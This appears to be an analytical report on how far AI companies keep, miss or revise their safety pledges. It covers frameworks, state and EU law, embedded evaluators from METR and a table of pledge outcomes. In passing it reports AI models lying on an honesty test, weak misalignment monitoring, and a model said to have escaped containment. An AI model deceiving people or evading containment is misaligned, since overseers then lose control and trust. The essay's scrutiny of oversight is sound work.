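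An outside grader can catch errors that a company overlooks. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's first Risk Report, it found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reported no remaining problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR also advised Anthropic to survey more people and offer them finer-grained answers. Both changes would also be sensible for a company polling its staff on the odds of meeting a goal.

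Anyone grading the Roadmap would need to see the parts that Anthropic lets all its full-time employees read but withholds from the public for security reasons. Anthropic recently committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than outside testers usually have. It could ask these evaluators to agree in advance on what counts as meeting each goal and to publish their verdicts.

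### Whether odds make a goal weaker

Publishing a 60% chance of success may make a goal less effective as a forcing function, because a manager short of engineers can take them from the project the company already half expects to fail. Locke and Latham's evidence on very hard goals gives some reason to doubt this. But those experiments varied the difficulty of the goals, and telling everyone that the boss sees a fair chance of failure might have a different effect. Anthropic met its red-teaming goal early despite the moderate label, but that is a single case, and nobody knows how fast the team would have worked without the label.

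Companies can also use published odds as an excuse. A company that misses a goal it had rated at 60% can say that it warned everyone. That is fair for one miss, but it becomes less believable with each further miss. If five independent goals each really had a 60% chance of being met, the chance of missing all five would be about 1%. A company with only two or three large goals could use this excuse for years, which is another reason to split them into smaller steps.

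Readers may never see the qualifier. Anthropic's goal for January 2027 is to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development *or* an explanation of why it decided not to. EconoTimes' headline, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), left out the alternative. If Anthropic publishes only an explanation, it will have met its goal, but people who remember the headline will think it failed. Anthropic made the alternative easy to miss by calling the goal a "policy framework" and leaving the alternative to the last sentence. Readers can miss a stated probability in the same way, so a company should put it in the goal's title and correct employees and journalists who leave it out.

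Zvi Mowshowitz raised a more basic objection. He thought a policy could in principle combine hard commitments with aspirational goals, but he found no hard commitments in Anthropic's new policy. This is slightly too sweeping, because outsiders can check whether Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on schedule. But he is right about the Roadmap. If Anthropic misses a Roadmap goal, it must discuss the miss in a Risk Report, but it can still release its next model.

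A company could attach a firm promise to an uncertain goal. For example, it might estimate a 60% chance of finishing a safeguard by month 15, and promise to hold back the model that needs it until the safeguard is done, with 95% confidence that it will keep that promise. People who depend on the safeguard could then rely on the promise, while the company could be candid about the date. If the company is less sure it would accept the delay, it should publish that probability too.

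## Relying on law and outside reviewers instead of promises

A company that publishes honest odds still writes its own pledge, interprets it, judges whether it has kept it and can change it later. Some critics think no confidence level can make up for that. Writing for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the problem is competitive pressure rather than negligent staff. A company that slows down loses ground to rivals that don't, and the pressure to weaken a pledge grows with the money at stake. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and compute providers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that cut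 into returns, so even a company founded to promote safety would have to act like one that maximises profit. If they are right, a company that sincerely estimates a 95% chance of keeping its pledge is probably overconfident, because the people who have to keep it will be under more pressure than the people who made the estimate.

Gallagher's examples show how much depends on who interprets the text. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher,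 thought the wording was clear. Nobody outside OpenAI had the power to settle the question before the release.

In August 2025, xAI pledged not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit did not apply to coding. A week is too short for new scientific findings or a competitor's progress to explain the failure.

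Others want governments to take the decision away from companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter that year asking developers to pause for six months and governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not pause quickly.

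The argument from competition is strongest for pledges to stop or delay. It is weaker for less demanding pledges, such as publishing a report every few months, because few investors would object to them.

### Whether law copies voluntary practice

Defenders of voluntary pledges reply that lawmakers need something to copy. Karnofsky and Hubinger both hoped that companies' policies would become regulation, and to some extent they did. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework much like the ones several had already written. Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Gallagher accepts that there was a reasonable case for starting with voluntary pledges, since the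 companies understood their systems best and no bill would have passed unless it built on what they already did.

Lawmakers adopted the format of the companies' safety frameworks but let the companies decide the content. No American state law or EU rule names a capability at which every developer must stop. After Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, Hubinger wrote that the case for these policies had depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely. He was right about the requirement to pause but too pessimistic about the documentation requirements.

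### What current law does with a published pledge

Three sets of rules now apply to safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Code of Practice (EU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the company must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework | A summary of its framework where needed to manage the risk; regulators receive the full text |
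| Must it follow the framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed |
| How it may change the framework | Freely, but it must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days | Much as in California | Freely, but it must record its reasons and send regulators the new text |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
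| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, noted an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects a company that honestly and reasonably misjudged a risk, but not one that claimed to follow a framework it knew it was ignoring.

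California's fines are small. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million during the bill's passage, and BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, gives the final figure as $1 million. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at close to $20 billion a year, and a company that size would earn $1 million in under half an hour. If holding a model back for a month cost the company 1% of that month's sales, it would lose about $17 million. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million, which is enough to matter to its executives.

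All three sets of rules also let a company avoid a violation by changing its framework before breaking it. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of not delivering a protection on time, and in three-quarters of those cases it expects the delay and amends the framework first. It then has only a 5% chance of violating the law, but the public still has a 20% chance of not getting the protection on time. The duty to explain each change publicly is still useful because it gives critics a dated, official explanation.

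Consumer-protection law can apply to claims that aren't in any framework. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had deceived people about how safe ChatGPT was, especially for children. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, observed that the legal theory concerned what OpenAI had told people about the product, whether or not the product was dangerous. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

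The suit is about a consumer product, so it may be a poor guide to how courts would treat a pledge to delay a dangerous model. But American law commonly treats a promise as deceptive if whoever made it never intended to keep it. A company's internal estimate of its chances of delivering, made when it pledged, could therefore become evidence. A company that broke its pledge would have much more to explain if staff had put those chances at 10% than if they had put them at 90%.

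### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

The break-even calculation implies that if breaking a pledge has worse consequences, a prudent company will want to be more confident of keeping it. In the engineering example, raising the required confidence from 80% to 90% would move the announced date from month 18 to month 23. The company could also drop the date and promise to "work towards" the protection, which would leave a court little to enforce.

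The best evidence that this happens comes from Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53 and already had the industry's most detailed pledges in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new requirements. Gallagher describes this document as significantly thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding protections for them. The law therefore required Anthropic to follow only the vaguer document. Differences in values or technology can't easily explain the contrast, since both texts came from the same company at about the same time. Legal exposure is the obvious explanation, though a company might also want a stable legal document alongside a policy that it revises every few months.

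Gallagher also mentions Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. This is weaker evidence, because Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite well before California passed SB 53, and he gave other reasons for it. OpenAI's escape clause also predates SB 53, by about five months.

A proper test would compare each large developer's framework before and after the laws took effect, and would include smaller developers that the laws don't cover. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether OpenAI, Google or xAI softened their wording because of the law. A maximum fine of $1 million should hardly affect how a billion-dollar company words its policy, so if the law did make Anthropic more cautious, it was probably because of the prospect of an investigation, with internal messages read out in court. The EU's much larger fines have been possible only since August.

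A framework with few commitments leaves very little for the law to enforce, though it might appeal to someone who thinks companies should pledge only what they are nearly certain to deliver, since it would mislead fewer people. Lawmakers could set a minimum that every framework must contain, so that a company could not reduce its liability by promising less. Gallagher asks for such minimum standards, along with independent checks and some barrier to weakening a commitment later. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has defended the lack of detailed requirements in SB 53, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't think the companies should either.

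### What embedded reviewers found at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so they could verify whether it kept to its safety practices and commitments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff have Anthropic equipment, desks in its offices and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Under the terms it described, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into them, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

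METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work with less access. In May it agreed with the February Risk Report's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very low risk related to automated research. But METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. The model's release had since produced better evidence, including METR's own tests.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August report for METR under the older terms. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the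 company's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. A company that meets its pledged safety standard because its models are weak could therefore fail to meet it with its next model.

The first assessment with deeper access followed on 5 November. METR had asked how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A doubling of the pace of progress would cross the automated-research threshold. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.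 METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that by that month, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. They also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. No outsider could have made these estimates from published material, but readers can't check them. The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged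 that the redactions made the work harder to check.

METR could publish its October review in full, but it had seen little. When it had seen much more, it had to withhold most of its best evidence. Greater access is still better, even with that restriction, because the evaluators corrected a misleading impression that the public could not have corrected. However, readers then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, and some are reluctant to do so.

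### Independence, evidence and authority

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, and METR accepts free use of the companies' models for its research, though it doesn't accept cash from them. It has received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors hold stakes in Anthropic. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

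These are real conflicts. METR's published criticisms count against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic, although nobody can know what a reviewer with fewer ties to the company would have written. Gyges's last objection is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, raised a different problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), shortly before the new access began. She argued that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wanted outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists could judge both the risk and the investigators for themselves.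 METR's November assessment fell well short of that ideal, though not by METR's choice. Her point about vagueness also applies to pledges with undefined terms, such as OpenAI's to "sufficiently" minimise a risk, because an evaluator cannot check whether they have been met.

Companies may not act even when outside testers report a clear finding. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Among other things, she wanted agreed ways of measuring risk, channels for reporting failed checks and a duty to fix whatever the testers find.

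The White House has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it refers only vaguely to future laws. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). A company can withdraw its promise to accept auditors just as it can withdraw the promises they would audit. Anthropic admitted METR's team within about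 two weeks of signing, but Amodei had committed to that before the accord existed.

Two proposals would give outsiders more power. Leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came up with the idea, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that can fine or expel American stockbrokers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require the leading developers to have embedded evaluators.

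Either could still check companies against weak rules. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework was easy to satisfy. In American accounting, an expert non-profit board writes the standards, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

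A federal law could also leave fewer enforceable rules than there are now. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in autumn 2026, was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

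## How many pledges have been kept, missed or rewritten

Nobody keeps an official register of AI safety pledges and their outcomes. The evidence on how often companies keep their pledges comes from a few counts by academics and campaigners, and from cases that journalists or the companies have made public. How a pledge fails also matters. A company misses a pledge if it has not done what it promised by the set date or when the set condition is met. It revises a pledge if it changes the text before the pledge falls due, and retires a pledge if it withdraws it without replacing it.

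### What the counts measure

The most thorough count covers the White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

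The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. Scores on individual indicators varied even more.

| What the company's documents had to show | Companies that earned the point |
| --- | --- |
| It reports what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
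| It reports which uses its models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| It shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Its red-teaming covers every risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about what they had done, so a company could keep most of its promises and still score badly. These figures therefore do not mean that companies broke half their promises. A company would score 53% if it did 80% of what it had promised and documented two-thirds of that, or if it did everything and documented just over half. The problem is worst for security, because companies have good reason to keep their methods private.

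The scoring was generous in other places. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they make no audio or image models. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual exploitation, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of that abuse. The two scorers agreed on 76% of their first judgements, but they would have agreed on 50% if each had awarded points at random about half the time. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on the broad wording of commitments such as "advancing privacy".

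The study also can't show that signing changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The seven that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that followed averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments.

The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to score, at least on its central point. METR had counted twelve frameworks by the end of that year, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. About 40% of the signatories had therefore still not kept the pledge most of a year after the deadline, even though it was easy to keep, had a fixed date and was made to two governments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

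The Midas Project (2025) was harsher, finding a week after the deadline that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to live up to every component of the pledge. Meta had published a framework before the summit, so it must have fallen short on content. Requiring every component is defensible, but it puts a company with one gap in the same group as one that published nothing.

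Even a published framework can be hard to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They also found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.

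The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) measures the quality of companies' safety practices, not whether they keep their pledges. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute published only the averages. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

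Its main finding about pledges is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own as their models approached a danger threshold. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of AI, and several of its reviewers are known for warning about its dangers, but anyone can confirm most of this finding by comparing the companies' old and new frameworks. The grades are a poor guide to whether a company keeps its pledges. Anthropic came first despite giving up the industry's best-known pause pledge, while DeepSeek failed, though it has published no framework and so had little to break. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights and leave safety controls to their customers.

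### Reports, tests and deadlines

Individual cases show more about why companies miss pledges. Several of the best-known missed pledges would have taken very little work to keep. In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish a safety report with each significant new model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, but did not publish a model card until three weeks later, and the card was six pages long. Google said that the release was experimental and that the report would come when the model became generally available, which is a weak excuse because the public could already use the model in March. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company told Time that it was fulfilling them.

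OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, and said it would not write one because the model was not at the frontier. Critics had reason to want a report, but OpenAI probably had not promised one. Its White House pledge covered only models beyond the existing frontier, and GPT-4.1 was weaker than some of OpenAI's other models.

xAI has the worst record on deadlines. Its contribution to the February 2025 summit was a draft that, according to Gallagher, consisted largely of placeholders. xAI said it would publish an updated version within three months, let that date pass without comment, and released a fuller framework in August. The week after that, it broke the framework's limit on dishonest models with its new coding model, at least on the plain reading of the text. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on the same test, just inside the 50% limit.

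Anthropic disclosed its own lapses, including the round of tests it finished three days late, and said it had used the extra time to improve the tests. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the policy needed more flexibility. A three-day delay hardly matters for safety, but it is useful evidence of how confident companies should be in their commitments, because Anthropic had full control over the schedule and good reason to keep to it, and still missed the date in the policy's first year.

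Anthropic was less open about its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. In October 2024, it reorganised the levels in its policy and left the promise out. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections to a model, in May 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely asked what had happened to the promise, and a spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. By then Anthropic had published some thresholds above ASL-3 and was testing its models against them, but it had not fully specified the protections that ASL-4 would require. It seems fair to count the pledge as revised and partly met.

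Whether Google kept one of its testing promises in February 2026 depends on what counts as a new model. Google promises in its framework to run new tests whenever an update materially increases performance. On 12 February, it released a version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that it had run additional evaluations and found the model safe. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If Google ran the additional tests before releasing Deep Think, it may have kept its promise to test but left the public with out-of-date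 results for a week.

### Computing power and protections

OpenAI promised superalignment 20% of its computing power over four years, which would have cost much more than producing a report. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month and said it would integrate the work more deeply into its other research. Because the four years had not run out, OpenAI had in effect retired the pledge rather than missed it. However, Fortune's sources said the team never received its allocation, which suggests that OpenAI had been failing to honour the pledge from the start.

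The pledge also became easier to keep over time, because it covered a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute had tripled every year, for example, that amount would have been less than 1% of it by the start of the fourth year. OpenAI could have honoured much of the pledge late with a small share of its compute, so the amount required doesn't alone explain why the pledge lapsed. The two people with the most reason to insist that OpenAI keep it, Leike and his co-leader Ilya Sutskever, had both left.

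Anthropic's promise of ASL-3 protections is the best-documented pledge that a company has kept. Anthropic made the promise in September 2023 and activated the protections on 22 May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. They included classifiers, limits on outgoing data, and approval by a second person for sensitive access. Anthropic's researchers had reported early in 2025 that one version of the classifiers added about 24% to the computing power needed to run a model. Anthropic kept the security half of the pledge less fully, since eight days before activation it stopped requiring the standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Still, the company held itself to most of a demanding promise for twenty months, and it applied the protections when the evidence was ambiguous and it could have argued for waiting.

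OpenAI kept a similar pledge. It later said that in June 2025 it had described the protections it was preparing as its models approached the High threshold in biology. In July it released ChatGPT Agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, with those protections in place. OpenAI too acted without firm proof that the model had reached the threshold. These cases received much less attention than the late model cards, though they did far more for safety.

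Before that, OpenAI had revised the rule it was applying. Fortune reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model posing more than a "medium" risk, a limit it dropped in April 2025. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Under either version, OpenAI could release a dangerous model once it had reduced the risk far enough. But the old framework required OpenAI to rate the remaining risk, while the new one requires only that OpenAI has "sufficiently" minimised it.

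The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was about this newer text. The safeguards OpenAI requires for a model rated High in cybersecurity include protection against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. That requirement has no exception for models that can't work alone for long periods. OpenAI's reading that such models are exempt relies on a neighbouring column, which mentions autonomy in describing the danger. That reading is therefore possible but strained, and OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

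Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project believed this breached both California's SB 53 and the framework. The group also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, found the case especially embarrassing because the law lets companies choose their own plans and change them as needed. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by clarifying the wording before the release.

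### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

Six months later, OpenAI seemed to provide a rare example of a company keeping a difficult pledge. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had determined that Astra posed a Critical cybersecurity risk, that its framework committed it to pausing development at that level, and that it had paused training for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had also described the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI's own statements support only part of this account.

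| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| July and after | Following the Hugging Face breach, stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then restored them one by one under new controls. Paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
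| 18 August | Said its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

In its September statement, OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra. The possible Critical rating contributed to the wider slowdown, but OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it confirmed the rating. The company therefore held back a large training run for safety reasons, but not after rating a model Critical.

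Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends on how closely one reads the text. It had promised to "halt further development" only until it had specified the safeguards, not necessarily until they were in place everywhere. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* warned in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI later listed its stricter controls within a day of concluding that Astra might qualify as Critical.

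OpenAI kept the pledge on the reading that best fits its wording, because it acted more than three weeks before the rating that would have triggered the pledge. A strict scorer could object that some Astra training continued, and that OpenAI never published a complete Critical standard against which anyone could check the controls. But the pledge required much less than most people would assume from the word "halt".

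The slowdown had drawbacks for OpenAI, which wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the inference it monitored. The company was also under commercial pressure. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, noted that some investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth and that its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion in the second quarter. But Liu also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected new models soon and thought the delay would affect later releases. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI first raised the alarm.

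Some of the online commenters Liu quoted wondered whether companies would start citing safety as the reason for stopping training runs that were going badly, since outsiders can't easily check the real reason. OpenAI restarted its run within weeks and released a strong model, which makes that explanation less likely here, though nobody outside the company can rule it out.

The pledge's effect is harder to judge, because a company whose model had just broken into someone else's systems would probably have paused some training even without a framework. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training again after an incident on 20 September. Anthropic initially said that its own guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but by November it was also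 delaying its next model, though no pledge clearly required it to. New evidence of danger seems to have influenced both companies at least as much as their pledges did.

### Whether companies keep the cheap pledges and drop the costly ones

Like Gallagher, the AI Safety Newsletter, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, says that companies weaken their commitments as the profits at stake grow. If that is right, pledges should be less likely to survive when keeping them would mean giving up more profit. The newsletter's early 2026 issue, *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, added that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all lacked a robust commitment not to release AI they judged highly dangerous.

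The table sorts the main cases by the effort or delay that keeping each pledge would have required when it came due. "Low" means a document or a round of tests, "moderate" means up to a few months' delay or a noticeable share of engineering or computing power, and "high" means a large share of the company's resources or an open-ended delay. These are rough judgements, and someone else might rate a few of the cases differently.

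| Pledge | Cost | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sixteen companies: publish a framework by February 2025 | Low | Ten had published one by the end of 2025 |
| Google: publish a safety report with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Low | Missed by three weeks |
| Anthropic: test models every three months | Low | Missed once by three days, then revised |
| xAI: update its draft framework within three months | Low | Missed by about three months |
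| Anthropic: define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Low | Revised, partly met |
| Google: run new tests on a much stronger Deep Think | Low | Disputed |
| Anthropic: put ASL-3 protections in place | Moderate | Kept, after narrowing the security standard |
| OpenAI: protect its first High model in biology | Moderate | Kept |
| OpenAI: release nothing above "medium" risk | Moderate | Revised |
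| xAI: deploy no model that lies more than half the time | Moderate | Missed, on the plain reading |
| OpenAI: guard GPT-5.3-Codex against misalignment | Moderate | Disputed, probably missed |
| OpenAI: halt work on a Critical model until it has specified safeguards | Moderate | Kept, on a lenient reading |
| Anthropic: give outside evaluators lasting access | Moderate | Kept so far, begun within weeks |
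| OpenAI: give superalignment 20% of its 2023 compute | High | Retired in effect |
| Anthropic: pause alone if protections are not ready | High | Revised in February 2026 |

The companies kept neither of the high-cost pledges, as the newsletter's argument would predict. But they kept four of the seven moderate ones, and none of the five low-cost pledges by single companies was an unqualified success. Taken at face value, the table would mean that AI companies are better at building defences against bioweapons than at publishing documents on time.

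A more likely explanation is that journalists write about missed pledges, such as a missing safety report, more often than kept ones. Suppose companies keep 90% of their easy pledges, and the press covers 80% of the failures but only 10% of the successes. Failures would then make up 47% of the cases anyone reads about (0.08 out of 0.17). The White House study avoids this bias because it scored every company on every indicator. It found that all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, though they also had an obvious commercial reason to do so.

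For costly protections, the bias probably runs the other way, because companies announce new safeguards with a blog post and a technical report, while a failure inside the company may never become public. Campaigners add their own bias. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* collects only contradictions and broken promises, and some entries contrast a chief executive's general support for regulation with lobbying on a particular bill. That may be hypocritical, but it isn't a broken pledge. Readers can't use the list to work out how often companies keep their word, because it omits the promises they kept.

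A tally of missed pledges is also distorted because it leaves out revised ones, such as Anthropic's pause pledge. Companies that promise more have more chances to fail. A company that keeps 17 of 20 pledges will face embarrassing stories about the three it missed, which a company that promised nothing will avoid.

The cost ratings may also be biased by hindsight, because it is easy to rate a pledge as high-cost once a company has abandoned it. There are also only two high-cost cases. Even if companies kept half of such pledges, there would be a one-in-four chance that both failed. The retreats by Google DeepMind and Meta that the Future of Life Institute's panel described strengthen the evidence that high-cost pledges fail, but those companies were reacting to the same competition, so their decisions are not independent evidence.

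The kept pledges offer only limited reassurance. In all three cases where a company promised protections for a dangerous model, it had them ready in time for release or had to wait only a few weeks. These cases provide a fair amount of evidence about whether companies can finish protections they have planned for, but very little about whether they would wait a year if they couldn't. A pledge whose condition has never arisen is no evidence on this point either, though a company may be tempted to count it as kept.

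As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues proposed that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they have done about each part and what they would have done anyway. If companies also listed every pledge on the day they made it, with an estimate of what it would cost to keep, researchers could compare cheap pledges with expensive ones without guessing how many kept pledges nobody had recorded.

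## How far public pledges and dates stood from what companies expected

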